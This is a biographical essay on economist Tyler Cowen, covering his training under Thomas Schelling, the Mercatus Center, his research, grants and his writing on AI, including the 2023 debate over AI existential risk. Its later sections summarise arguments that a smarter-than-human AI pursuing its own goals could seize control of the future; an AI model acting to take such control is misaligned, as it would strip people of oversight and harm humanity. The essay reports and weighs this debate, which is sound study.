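# Tyler Cowen: his career in economics and his writing on artificial intelligence

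## Education, early research and the Mercatus Center, to 2003

Tyler Cowen (born 21 January 1962) is an American economist at George Mason University, a public university in northern Virginia, and co-writes the daily economics blog Marginal Revolution. He has written about artificial intelligence (AI) for a general audience since 2013. His latest book, according to Athenaeum Review's *Tyler Cowen*, deals with a "Pending AI Revolution", and he encourages people to read it with an AI assistant or to use the assistant instead of reading it.

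Cowen grew up in New Jersey. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, he said he became interested in economics at 13, when he began borrowing books from the public library in River Vale. The economics book that impressed him most was Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom*. At 14 he read Friedrich Hayek, whom he found deeper than Friedman but less practical, and by about the same age he had started on Adam Smith. Because he started with old books and worked forward, he learned late much of what other economists learn in graduate school, and he thinks this left him able to reason "like an earlier economist". He also credits the decade, because he thinks inflation, high marginal tax rates and communism were easy issues for a young believer in free markets, in a way that climate change is not.

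Cowen entered economics through a teacher, Richard Fink, who ran a programme at Rutgers University in Austrian economics, the school of Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. When Fink moved to George Mason University in 1980, Cowen and three other Rutgers students followed him, according to "Building an Economic Powerhouse" (2014) in the university's magazine, *The Mason Spirit*. Cowen took his bachelor's degree in economics at George Mason in 1983. He told the magazine that Fink taught him to defend his assertions, and that the two wrote an article together while he was still an undergraduate. The article, his first in a leading journal, appeared in the *American Economic Review* in September 1985. It criticised the school in which he had trained, arguing that the "evenly rotating economy", an imaginary economy in which the same events repeat without change, was inconsistent. Mises and his follower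 Murray Rothbard had used the construct as a tool of analysis.

### Harvard and Thomas Schelling

Cowen went on to Harvard, spent 1985–86 at the University of Freiburg in Germany, and received his doctorate in 1987. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists his thesis as *Essays in the Theory of Welfare Economics* and his adviser as Thomas Schelling. Welfare economics is the study of how to judge whether one state of the economy is better for people than another. Cowen had read Schelling years before he arrived at Harvard and went to seek him out. His formal fields were the more conventional ones of public finance and industrial organisation. He told the Hoover Institution that he learned nothing in half his classes and that the other half, including Larry Summers's, were superb.

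Schelling (1921–2016) studied how people bargain, threaten and coordinate when each person's best move depends on what others will do. When Schelling shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2005, Cowen explained Schelling's work with examples on Marginal Revolution (2005). A car salesman gains by saying that his boss will not allow a discount, because having fewer choices can strengthen a bargainer's position. Schelling called this precommitment. A threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to believe, since a country that has lost everything gains nothing by striking back. The threat becomes more credible if the country binds itself in advance, leaves something to chance, or has a leader who seems partly crazy. Two people who agree to meet for lunch but forget to set a time will both think of noon, which is a "focal point". A city can become segregated even though nobody wants segregation, if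 each family moves away whenever it is in the minority. Schelling also wrote about self-control, an interest that he told Cowen came from his own attempts to quit smoking.

Cowen has praised Schelling's general approach more often than he has listed specific lessons from him. He called Schelling "my mentor at Harvard", admired his "deeply philosophical and humanistic approach to economics", and wrote that game theory before him had been mostly "an abstract desert". When Schelling died, Cowen described him in Marginal Revolution's *Thomas Schelling has passed away* (2016) as a "true role model and important advisor". The economist Rajiv Sethi (2017) describes Schelling's method more fully in *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive*. He writes that Schelling relied on close observation, precise reasoning and simple models with surprising properties, at a time when economic theory was turning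 into applied mathematics. Much of Cowen's writing in the 1990s fits this description of Schelling's method. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2005) was not surprised to learn that Schelling had been Cowen's mentor, and wrote in *Economics Nobel for Schelling and Aumann*, "You can see it in the way he thinks about problems".

Cowen told the Hoover Institution that Schelling was also instrumental in getting him a job at the University of California, Irvine, which he needed because he was "already too much in the George Mason bubble". *Vita* lists him as an assistant and then an associate professor there from 1987 to 1989. At Irvine he met Amihai Glazer, with whom he wrote papers for nearly two decades. He returned to George Mason in 1989, where he has been a professor of economics ever since and has held the Holbert L. Harris Chair of Economics since 2000.

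### The Mercatus Center

The Mercatus Center (Latin for "market") is a privately funded research centre at George Mason that trains graduate students and produces market-oriented work on public policy. It grew out of Fink's Center for the Study of Market Processes. Accounts of the founding differ slightly. The Mercatus Center's *Richard Fink* biography places it at Rutgers in 1977, while The Mason Spirit gives 1978 and names the industrialist Charles Koch as co-founder. The centre often uses 1980, the year Fink brought it to Virginia. SourceWatch's *Mercatus Center*, an entry in a watchdog wiki, traces the first money to Fink's visit to Koch in Wichita, Kansas. Fink joined Koch Industries in 1990, became an executive vice president and kept a seat on the Mercatus board.

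The Mercatus Center is legally an independent non-profit organisation. According to a question-and-answer page it published around 2018, it takes no money from the university or any government. It financially supported more than 65 graduate students at the university in the 2018–19 school year and has helped the university attract more than a dozen professors. The university has formal control over one post, the faculty director, who is appointed by the provost and reports to the provost. The page attributes 58% of the centre's support to foundations, 40% to individuals and 2% to businesses. These figures may be older than the page, and they reveal little about influence, since money from a foundation endowed by an industrialist counts as foundation support. The centre states that its scholars choose their own projects and do no research for hire.

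According to the Mercatus Center's *History and Timeline*, Cowen became general director in 1998, and the centre took its present name the next year. Sources have since described his role differently. The Mason Spirit called him both director and chair of the board in 2014. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, listed him as "chairman and general director" in its biography *Tyler Cowen*, from about 2017. By about 2018 the centre was calling him faculty director, and its current profile, also titled *Tyler Cowen*, lists him as "chairman and faculty director".

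An executive director, rather than Cowen, has run the Mercatus Center day to day for years. Daniel Rothschild held that post from June 2014 to June 2024 and oversaw all programmes and operations, according to the center's *Daniel M. Rothschild* page. Benjamin Klutsey succeeded him on 1 June 2024, according to the center's announcement. A 2016 source that calls Cowen the director is therefore right about his title, and a recent one that calls Klutsey the director refers to the executive post.

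### Early research

Cowen published on an unusually wide range of subjects before 2003. With Randall Kroszner, later a governor of the Federal Reserve, he wrote on monetary theory and on Scottish banking before 1845. In 1992 he and the philosopher Derek Parfit published "Against the Social Discount Rate", which opposed discounting between generations. A social discount rate reduces the weight of a benefit for every year that it lies in the future; at 5% a year, a life saved a century from now counts for less than a hundredth of a life saved today. In 1996 Cowen published two papers, one of them titled "Why I Do Not Believe in the Cost-Disease", on the economist William Baumol's account of why sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of the economy. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while wages elsewhere have risen, so concerts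 should become more and more expensive.

#### When watching people makes them work less

The Schelling style is easiest to see in a short theoretical paper from the same year, *More monitoring can induce less effort* (Cowen and Glazer, 1996). Economists had generally assumed that workers shirk more when their employer knows less about what they do. Cowen and Glazer showed that under some conditions workers shirk less when the employer knows less.

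Their example is an exam. Suppose the pass mark is 70%. If the exam has many questions, a student who has mastered slightly more than 70% of the material is practically certain to pass and has no reason to learn the rest. If it has only one question, she is certain to pass only if she knows everything. For a student who already knows 90% of the material, learning the rest raises the chance of passing a one-question exam from 90% to 100%. On a ten-question exam with a pass mark of seven, it raises the chance from about 98.7% to 100%. The longer exam therefore gives her less reason to study, even though it measures her knowledge more accurately.

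In the general model an agent (the worker or student) shirks on a share S of his tasks. The principal (the employer or examiner) hears accurate reports about some of these tasks. The number of reports, H, varies by chance around an average M, and a higher M means closer monitoring. The principal awards a fixed prize if she hears at least one report and the share of bad ones is no higher than a threshold k. The agent's chance of winning is then

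P(S) = Σ [e^(−M) M^H / H!] × Σ [C(H, B) S^B (1 − S)^(H−B)]

where the first sum runs over every H from 1 upwards and the second over every number of bad reports, B, from 0 to the largest whole number within kH. The first bracket is the chance of hearing exactly H reports, and the second is the chance that exactly B of them are bad.

With perfect information, the agent is certain to win the prize if his shirking, S, is at or below k, and certain not to if it is above. If the prize is worth the effort, he shirks exactly as much as k allows. An agent who had stayed below k because of uncertainty will therefore shirk more once the principal sees everything. One who had been above k may shirk less to reach the threshold, or may decide that the prize is out of reach and stop trying. Even when better information reduces shirking, the principal may be worse off because she pays out the prize more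 often.

Cowen and Glazer drew some odd advice from this. A firm might rotate its managers, because people work hard to impress a new boss who knows nothing about them. It might also erase a worker's good record, since a run of favourable reports lets him work less hard.

Cowen and Glazer state two restrictions on their argument. The prize must be fixed and indivisible, like tenure, a promotion or a pass mark, and the principal must award it on impressions that no outsider can verify. If she could divide the prize and reset the standard after each report, the agent would always have something left to work for. These restrictions exclude many ordinary jobs, in which pay varies with output. Laboratory evidence on monitoring in general leans towards the conventional view. In *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, Dickinson and Villeval found that most subjects worked harder when a principal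 monitored them, though effort fell somewhat above a certain level of monitoring. They attribute that drop to personal relations between principal and agent and to concerns about how the proceeds are shared, so their experiment does not test Cowen and Glazer's threshold.

#### Markets and art

*In Praise of Commercial Culture*, which Harvard University Press published in 1998, brought Cowen reviews outside economics. In it he disputes the belief that commerce degrades art, and calls the market economy a "vital but underappreciated institutional framework" for many artistic visions at once. Part of his reasoning is that an artist with one aristocratic patron must please that patron, whereas an artist who sells to a large and wealthy public can earn a living from a minority of buyers who share a taste. Sawhill, reviewing the book, summarized this part as the claim that art has had no better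 friend than capitalism. Cowen applies the argument to artists whom established institutions shut out, such as the black rhythm and blues musicians whom the major record companies turned down.

The cost of materials matters to art as much as customers do. The reviewer for Salon (1998) picked out the detail that a single Gutenberg Bible took the skins of more than 300 sheep. When materials cost that much, somebody rich has to approve the project first, so cheaper materials let more people make art without asking permission.

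In *An Economic Theory of Avant-Garde and Popular Art* (2000), Cowen and Alex Tabarrok treated the artist as a worker who chooses between income from sales and the satisfaction of pleasing himself. They used this model to explain why high and low culture diverge and why so many artists dislike the market. They also examined how the choice depends on the amount of capital a medium needs. A poet, for example, can ignore the public more easily than a film director, who has to pay for a crew and equipment.

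*Is moolah the muse of great art?*, a review in Times Higher Education, argued that Cowen had not quite proved his case, because "quantity and diversity do not always lead to quality". It pointed out that much great art had narrow-minded rulers for patrons, and that those rulers were the governments of their day. This is a serious objection, because Cowen's economics can show that markets produce more art, of more kinds, for more people, but not that the art is good. For that he has to judge the art itself, and here even friendly readers found him weak. Salon recommended his first 120 pages as an introduction to the economics of Western art but thought him "woefully underequipped as a critic". The libertarian Mises Review complained that he praised exactly the work that opponents of the market cite as proof of decline. These criticisms weaken his claim about greatness more than his claim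 about audiences and incomes.

Cowen extended the argument internationally in *Creative Destruction* (2002), which defends trade between cultures. In August 2003, he and Tabarrok, who had earned his doctorate under Cowen at George Mason in 1994, started the blog Marginal Revolution.

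## Blog, columns, podcast and grants, 2003 to 2022

### Marginal Revolution and the online courses

The blog takes its name from the "marginal revolution" of the 1870s, when economists began to explain prices by the value of one more unit of a good. Its motto is "Small steps toward a much better world". Cowen has posted almost every day since August 2003, usually more than once. His typical post is a few lines long, with a link to a paper or news story, an excerpt and a short remark that may not reveal what he thinks of it. He also posts a daily list of links and a running series on odd things for sale, "Markets in everything". Sometimes he writes as Tyrone, an imaginary brother who argues the opposite of what Cowen believes. Tabarrok posts less often and usually argues a case at greater length.

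Rob Wiblin, an Australian who became director of research at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, told Cowen that the blog had prompted him to study economics and that he had probably spent thousands of hours reading it. He said this in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), an episode of Conversations with Tyler.

Cowen and Tabarrok also wrote an introductory textbook, *Modern Principles of Economics*, which was in its second edition by 2012. That year they opened Marginal Revolution University, a website of free economics courses taught in short videos, beginning with development economics. Cowen has also written about his politics on the blog, where in January 2020 he called his position "state capacity libertarianism", meaning free markets and a government strong enough to build infrastructure, fund science and enforce the law.

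### Newspaper columns

Cowen wrote for the New York Times for about ten years, sharing a business-section slot with other economists. In July 2016 he became a staff columnist at Bloomberg View, later renamed Bloomberg Opinion. His first column there used historical research to argue that the attempted coup in Turkey would do little harm to the country's economy (Roush, 2016, *Cowen joins Bloomberg View as columnist*). Many of his columns similarly use research to question the obvious reaction to an event in the news. He wrote about the language model GPT-3 for Bloomberg in 2020 and left for The Free Press in 2025.

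### The Great Stagnation

Cowen made his best-known economic argument in a short 2011 e-book, *The Great Stagnation*. He argued that the United States had grown quickly by picking "low-hanging fruit", or large, easy gains. Settlers had cheap, fertile land. Schools taught clever children who would once have left early. About one in sixteen young Americans finished high school in 1900, and most did by 1960. Inventions such as electricity and the car spread to nearly every household. A country can make each of these gains only once. Cowen thought that most of them were used up by the early 1970s, and that this explained why median family income, which had roughly doubled since the late 1940s, rose much more slowly afterwards.

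Cowen accepted that the internet, the obvious counterexample, was a major invention, but thought much of its benefit came as free enjoyment. The internet produced less revenue and fewer jobs than the car had, so it did less to raise incomes or help governments pay their debts.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, interpreted the same income data differently. In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), he and Andrew McAfee argued that technology was moving too fast for many workers, rather than stagnating. They pointed out that productivity had grown well in the 2000s. They thought median income had fallen behind because computers were taking over routine work and the gains went to people with scarce skills or capital. This is a good objection to Cowen's use of median income, which can stall even while innovation is healthy. The productivity figures fit Cowen's view better, since US productivity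 growth slowed again in the mid-2000s and stayed low for most of the following decade.

Cowen expected the stagnation to end, and he wrote in the book's subtitle that America would "(Eventually) Feel Better". He told Wiblin that growth comes in spurts. Fossil fuels and machines produced one spurt, which faded once cars and factories were about as good as they were going to get. He thought the next might come from the internet and artificial intelligence, which in 2018 were "not quite here yet".

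### Conversations with Tyler

Cowen started his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, in 2015. The Mercatus Center produces it and publishes full transcripts. Most episodes are long interviews with one guest. Guests have included the investor Peter Thiel, the economist Esther Duflo and the novelist Margaret Atwood. Cowen's rule is to have the conversation he wants, which may not be the one listeners want. He spends little time on introductions, asks narrow questions about the guest's work and changes the subject often. He also asks guests whether various things are overrated or underrated.

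Cowen prepares by reading the guest's books and papers, and often other people's work on the same subjects. This overlaps with what he reads anyway. When Wiblin brought up *Time Biases*, a new book by the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, Cowen had already read about half of it and could explain how it differed from his own. His method suits guests who are tired of standard questions, but his quick changes of subject leave him less time to press a weak answer.

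### Stubborn Attachments

Stripe Press published *Stubborn Attachments* in October 2018. In it Cowen argues that a society should aim for the highest rate of economic growth it can sustain, as long as it respects human rights.

The argument depends on compounding. Income that grows at a yearly rate g is (1 + g)^t times as large after t years. A century of growth at 1% multiplies income by about 2.7, and a century at 2% by about 7.2. A country with an average income of $50,000 would end the century at about $135,000 with 1% growth and $362,000 with 2%. After two centuries, the multiples are about 7 and 52. Cowen compares a growing economy to the "Crusonia plant", imagined by the economist Frank Knight, which keeps growing forever.

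Cowen uses these large differences to get around an old problem in welfare economics. Almost every policy helps some people and hurts others, and many economists doubt that anyone can add up the gains and losses objectively. Cowen replies that this doubt matters less when the differences are large enough. He thinks a society three to five times as rich as another is plainly better, and he cites where people choose to migrate as evidence.

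The argument also requires people to care about the distant future, and Cowen supported this with the case against discounting that he had made with Parfit in 1992. He told Wiblin that an ordinary discount rate can make a nickel today worth more than the survival of the world hundreds of years from now. He accepts discounting a company's cash flow but not human well-being. He asks whether astronauts would matter less if they flew at close to the speed of light and came home centuries later, having aged only a little.

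Cowen gives rights much less attention. He told Wiblin that some acts, such as torturing and killing babies, are wrong even if they raise growth, and he called his treatment of rights "a kind of placeholder". He left open whether people have a right to be rescued as well as a right not to be attacked. A broad right to be helped could justify a good deal of redistribution, which he ranks below growth.

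### Growth and existential risk

Wiblin agreed with most of the book's premises but drew a different conclusion. If the distant future matters as much as the present, he asked, why try to speed up growth rather than make sure that civilisation survives? Cowen answered that he was arguing for *sustainable* growth, which a collapse would end, and that growth and safety usually go together. Poor societies, he said, get conquered or cannot cope with drought. If the United States stopped growing, it would have less to spend on defence and science, and he thought many free countries would then fall or become unfree. Early drafts of the book, which he had worked on for about 20 years, contained much more on existential risk. He cut this material because other writers had covered the subject, but said he had not repudiated any of it.

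Wiblin said he would almost always advise someone to work on preventing nuclear war rather than on growth, because so few people do. Cowen, who had studied under Schelling, called nuclear weapons "always the number one issue" and put the chance of a nuclear exchange between two countries within 30 years at about 5%. He also saw at least a 10% chance that civilisation would fall back to a much poorer and more violent state within a thousand years. But he thought most people could do something to raise growth, while he did not know what working against nuclear war would mean for someone outside government. He offered to fund good ideas.

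He also doubted that people could choose to stop. Even if the world would survive only if everyone lived like hobbits, he said, getting there would take brutal totalitarian rule and might bring the war closer. "We can't just slam the brakes on the car", he told Wiblin, so the best chance was to make dangerous technologies safer. He opposed a world government, expected parents to evade rules on genetic engineering by going abroad, and thought that campaigns that frighten voters usually backfire. He was more worried about surveillance and AI, which he together called one of the two or three biggest issues facing the world.

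Wiblin worried that technology was improving faster than the institutions that control it. Cowen thought the reverse, because most growth in countries such as China and India came from better management and incentives rather than new inventions. This does not quite answer Wiblin, because a country can learn to run its factories well without getting better at controlling weapons.

A simple example shows where they differ. Suppose civilisation lasts 10,000 years and living standards eventually level off. Reaching that level 50 years sooner improves 0.5% of the period, whereas cutting the chance of an early collapse by one percentage point saves about 1% of it on average. On these assumptions, the small gain in safety is worth more than the 50 years of progress. Cowen's position is therefore strongest where growth itself makes the world safer, or where nobody knows how to reduce the risk directly.

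Cowen conceded that his argument fails if civilisation is likely to end soon, because growth would then have no long future to improve. People would have to fall back on plain moral rules. He called this pessimism the main rival to his view and said he had not refuted it.

### Emergent Ventures

In the same interview Cowen described a new project, Emergent Ventures, which gives grants and fellowships to people whose ideas are too odd, small or hard to measure for other foundations. The Mercatus Center (2018) launched it with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation, Peter Thiel's charity. By May 2019 the project had raised more than $4.25 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen’s Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* (2019).

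Cowen set out the rules on the blog in *Emergent Ventures, a new project to help foment enlightenment* (2018). Applicants of any age and from any country send a proposal of up to 1,500 words. Cowen reviews every proposal himself, without a screening committee. Winners usually have to submit a one- or two-page report about a year later. The application form asked for a mainstream view that the applicant "absolutely" agreed with, a trick question for people used to showing off their contrarian opinions. Cowen told Wiblin that he looks first at the person, as venture capitalists do, and turns down some good proposals because the applicants will find money elsewhere.

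In a questionnaire on the American Economic Association's website, Cowen added that he sends many proposals to outside reviewers, especially in technical fields he does not know well, but makes the final decision alone. Rejected applicants get no feedback. Previous winners recommend new candidates to him almost every day, which helps him find unknown people but may favour those who already know a winner. He has urged other donors to copy the model. In *Philanthropy “Pop-Ups,” Risk-Taking, and the Value of Small Bets*, he imagined funds run for a few years by a single "benign autocrat", such as the psychologist Steven Pinker.

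The programme has since added branches for India, Africa and the Caribbean, and Ukraine. George Mason University (2025) lists among its successes a start-up that used data analysis to identify more than 150,000 prisoners who could safely leave prison early. Such cases show that some of Cowen's grants succeeded, but not that he chooses better than a committee would, because nobody has compared his grant recipients with similar applicants he turned down.

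### Fast Grants

The pandemic let Cowen try quick decisions on a much larger scale. According to Fortune (2023), Fast Grants began with a five-minute call in March 2020 between Cowen and Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe. The two had found that leading virologists were waiting to hear whether they could use their existing grants to work on Covid-19. Cowen, Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu later described the programme in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), published by the venture capital firm a16z.

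They launched it about ten days after having the idea, using the system Mercatus had built for Emergent Ventures. The form took less than half an hour to fill in. Only scientists who ran their own laboratories or research programmes and already worked on Covid-19 could apply. The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 in the first week. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, assessed the applications. At least three read each successful application, but they did not have to agree, since the founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported. The first decisions came within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide.

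During 2020, Fast Grants raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, averaging roughly $190,000 each. Mercatus kept less than 3% for overhead. One grant went to a Yale team that showed saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs. Others paid for trials of existing drugs and for laboratories that tracked new variants.

When the founders surveyed recipients, 64% said that the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said that it had sped up their work by a few months. Their answers about ordinary funding were just as striking:

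| Survey answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Spend more than a quarter of their time on grant applications | 57% |
| Would change their research "a lot" if they could spend existing funding freely | 78% |
| Would become more ambitious with flexible funding | 81% |
| Would work outside their usual field | 62% |
| Would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely | 44% |

Only 81 recipients answered, fewer than a third of the total, and they were judging a programme that had given them money. The founders wrote that most recipients might eventually have found money elsewhere, that many grants led to no useful discovery, and that the programme did not speed up the vaccines. Their best guess was that it brought some important work forward by about six months. They had expected to help scientists outside the most prestigious universities, but a large share of the grants went to the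 top twenty institutions.

### Grants for work on AI

The first round of Emergent Ventures grants, which Cowen announced in *Emergent Ventures grant recipients, the first cohort* (2018), paid for an 18-year-old economics student to visit San Francisco and meet the "rationality community", a loose network of people interested in reasoning, many of whom were also concerned about the dangers of advanced AI.

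Leopold Aschenbrenner later became the best-known grant recipient in AI. Cowen announced his grant in *Progress Studies tranche of Emergent Ventures* (2019), when Aschenbrenner was 17, and linked to his paper on existential risk. The paper addressed the question that had divided Cowen and Wiblin. In Aschenbrenner's model, people care more about safety as they become richer, so faster growth can raise risk for a time but lower it over the long run. This result assumes that spending on safety can keep up with the dangers that growth creates. Aschenbrenner later worked at OpenAI, which fired him, and then wrote a widely read manifesto on AI. By October 2025 he ran a hedge fund of more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

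In April 2022 Cowen opened a separate fund for AI researchers in emerging economies, with a gift from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He wrote in *AI for Emergent Ventures* (2022) that credential requirements, slow reviews and ageism kept talented people from seeking support. He did not say how large the gift was, and his lists of winners give names and purposes but not the amounts awarded.

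Most of the AI grants on these lists support people who use or build AI. Marginal Revolution lists about a dozen such projects in the seven general rounds from the 28th to the 34th, including one to interpret legal codes with language models. Only two grants have descriptions that mention AI safety, and they went to Kaavya Kumar, a 16-year-old in Singapore, and Ivan Zhang in San Francisco. Later rounds included a few grants on related subjects. Cowen announced in *Emergent Ventures winners, 45th cohort* (2025) that Adria Moret in Barcelona had received one for philosophical work meant to help language models understand animal welfare. In July 2026, *Emergent Ventures winners, 56th cohort* (2026) listed Wilhelm Hedenskog, an 18-year-old in Gothenburg who works on AI evaluations, and Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel in Brussels, who received a grant for a project on preparing Europe for transformative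 AI.

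## From chess computers to GPT-4: his writing on AI, 2013 to 2024

### Average Is Over

Cowen first wrote about AI at length in *Average Is Over*, the September 2013 sequel to *The Great Stagnation*. He asked who would prosper once machines became good at mental work, and he built on *Race Against the Machine*, in which Brynjolfsson and McAfee had disagreed with him two years earlier.

His model was freestyle chess, in which teams may consult any chess programs. By the late 1990s a computer could beat the world champion, but for some years a person working with a program could still beat a program working alone. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won a freestyle tournament against teams that included grandmasters. They were good at running several programs at once, noticing where the programs recommended different moves and deciding which recommendation to follow. Cowen expected this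 kind of skill to matter in much professional work too.

He therefore forecast a divided economy. A minority of highly educated people who worked well with automated systems would become rich, while most others would earn little and get by on cheap goods and very cheap housing. Online courses would take over much of teaching, and teachers would become more like personal trainers, mainly keeping students motivated. In the last chapter he predicted a society in which people "fend for themselves much more than they do now".

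Matthew Yglesias, reviewing the book for Slate, noted that Cowen had blamed stagnant incomes on slow technological progress in one book and on fast progress in the next. Yglesias thought the two books were consistent if policy was the real problem, since Cowen favoured reforms that would spread the gains but doubted that politicians would adopt them. The Economist thought Cowen worried too little about the appeal of demagogues in a democracy where most people are getting poorer.

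The freestyle chess that Cowen used as an example now looks like a passing stage, because programs kept improving until a human partner added almost nothing. His view of which skills will be valuable has also changed. In 2013 he saw skill with software as the great dividing line. In a 2023 list, quoted in *AI #15*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, he expected AI to lower the value of routine office work, memorised facts and many forms of labour, and to raise the value of charisma, physical coordination and physical skills, which software lacks.

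### GPT-3 and the talk at St Andrews

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, gave a limited group of people access to its language model GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. Cowen mentioned it on his blog on 19 July and two days later published a Bloomberg column about it, *Artificial Intelligence Is the Hope 2020 Needs* (2020). He called the model a contender for the most newsworthy event of a year that already had a pandemic and a presidential election, and compared it to giving computers the skill with words that they had long had with numbers. In *The case for GPT-3* (2020), his extract from the column, he explained that the model simply guesses what text should come next, using 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), ten times as many as earlier competitors.

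Cowen thought GPT-3 could translate, answer email, do some programming and help with medical diagnoses, and might one day serve as a therapist. He thought it could also beat Google at many searches and support an ecosystem of new companies. He quoted these predictions later in *That was then, this is now* (2025), and he had reason to be pleased with them, because he made them more than two years before ChatGPT. He was too generous in calling GPT-3 "generally good at common sense", since it still made many elementary mistakes.

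Cowen was enthusiastic about AI, but not about the people who feared it most. In December 2022 he gave a talk at the University of St Andrews on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. One part of the movement pays for things like malaria prevention, and another tries to reduce existential risk. *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) quotes a transcript of the talk, in which he said that concern about existential risk often took the form of worry that AI "may pulp us into paperclips". The phrase refers to a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips because someone gave it that goal. He found the question of how this worry had become attached to fighting malaria interesting, both historically and sociologically.

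### The essay of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. On 27 March, Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, his fullest statement of his position on AI up to then.

He began by saying that nearly all living Americans have taken for granted that the United States dominates much of the world and keeps them fairly safe, and that there is no "truly radical technological change". In his view, they have lived in a bubble "outside of history". He thought AI was about to bring radical technological change, and that the wars and tensions over Ukraine and Taiwan might also end the political calm.

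He then argued that although short-term forecasts of a new technology can work, nobody is good at medium- or long-term ones. Nobody in the early years of the printing press had any real idea what it would do, and people were no better at foreseeing the effects of fossil fuels. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also helped to bring on the wars of religion and spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He wrote that anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

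He concluded from this that the right attitude to predictions of doom is "radical agnosticism", because every specific scenario is unlikely. He called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future anyone might imagine. He also thought that long arguments about the subject mislead the people who make them, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated society will adapt. In his view, the longer people reason from a blank slate, the gloomier they get.

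Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that the old stability is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so people face radical uncertainty either way and can only choose whether to get something in return. Going ahead, he argued, would make intelligence much more widely available, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership. Waiting might produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem (making AI systems do what people intend). He saw no hope of an international agreement, because governments could not revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He ended by urging his readers to "take the plunge".

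He still favoured work on alignment, as a normal part of improving any technology, and said he had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures. The essay extends the argument he made to Wiblin in 2018 against trying to stop technology.

The economics writer Noah Smith liked the essay but disputed its starting premise, writing that the world had already been going through radical technological change for more than a decade (Smith, 2023). That premise is a new form of the argument in *The Great Stagnation*, so a reader who rejected the book has less reason to accept that AI will be such a sharp break. Cowen's critics concentrated on his argument about forecasting, which does not depend on that premise.

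### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the best-known reply. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accused Cowen of reasoning that since nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%. He thought things would more likely than not turn out well, but said this would not improve that argument.

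Alexander tried three interpretations of Cowen's argument, using the example of an alien starship a hundred miles long that astronomers spot on its way to Earth. Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions rarely destroy humanity, so estimates of the risk should start very low. But the estimate depends on what one compares AI with. None of a hundred major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander countered that about a dozen times in human evolution a more intelligent species has followed a less intelligent one, and the older species has died out every time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

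Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures. Listing a hundred things the aliens might be, such as missionaries, scientists or traders who need uranium, does not reduce the chance of an attack to 1%, because the possibilities are not equally likely. Alexander also considered the idea that a danger should be treated as zero until someone proves it exists. He compared this with early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, but only because nobody had studied the question.

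Alexander is right about the central step in Cowen's essay. Suppose AI could destroy civilisation in twenty different ways, each with a 1% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 18%. We can therefore infer little about the total risk from the fact that each scenario is unlikely.

Alexander's own rule for dealing with ignorance is weaker. He wrote that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But that figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities, since someone equally ignorant about three possible outcomes could not give each of them 50%. Alexander had just found the same mistake in the list of alien motives. His argument shows that Cowen had not established that the risk is low, but it does not support Alexander's own estimate of 33%, which he based on his long study of the question.

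### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz answered the essay almost line by line. He shares much of Cowen's outlook, including support for economic growth and dislike of most regulation. He would have accepted the argument for almost any other technology, and he did accept it for GPT-4. He disagreed about AI that becomes more intelligent than people, which he did not regard as a tool.

He argued that broad predictions can succeed where detailed ones fail. Someone who saw the first fires could not have foreseen steam engines, but could have guessed that humans would use fire to control more of nature, spread across the Earth and destroy much of what other animals need. Similarly, he thought that a system that is smarter and faster than people, can copy itself and has goals would probably end up controlling the future, and that most of the goals it might have would leave little room for humans. Because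 his prediction did not depend on the details of how this would happen, the improbability of any one story did not reassure him.

This goes further than Alexander's reply because it offers a reason to think the risk is high. But that reason depends on the strong assumptions that such systems will pursue their own goals, that people will fail to align them, and that no other people or machines will be able to hold them back. Cowen's warning about long chains of argument has some force here, since each of these assumptions could be wrong.

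In response to the plane analogy, Mowshowitz wrote that if everyone must fly eventually, it makes sense to work on the plane's safety first. He agreed that progress would not stop and said he had no hope of preventing GPT-5, but he wanted to separate the question of what to do from the question of how dangerous AI is. He imagined a 50% chance of extinction if the United States builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China does. Given those figures, an American might reasonably decide to go ahead, even though the danger could not be called distant.

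### Cowen's answer

By 30 March, the blog post *AI risks* (2023) had already linked to the essay, to the replies by Alexander, Smith and Mowshowitz, and to Cowen's answer to Alexander. Cowen gave that answer in a single item of *Thursday assorted links* (2023), one of his daily lists. He said he was a big fan of Alexander but called Alexander's reply a "gross misrepresentation". He complained that Alexander had ignored his main point, that "this is all happening anyway", as well as his arguments about China and for reasoning from history. He added that people cannot make AI much safer until they have seen more of it, and that long treatments of the subject tend to be pessimistic.

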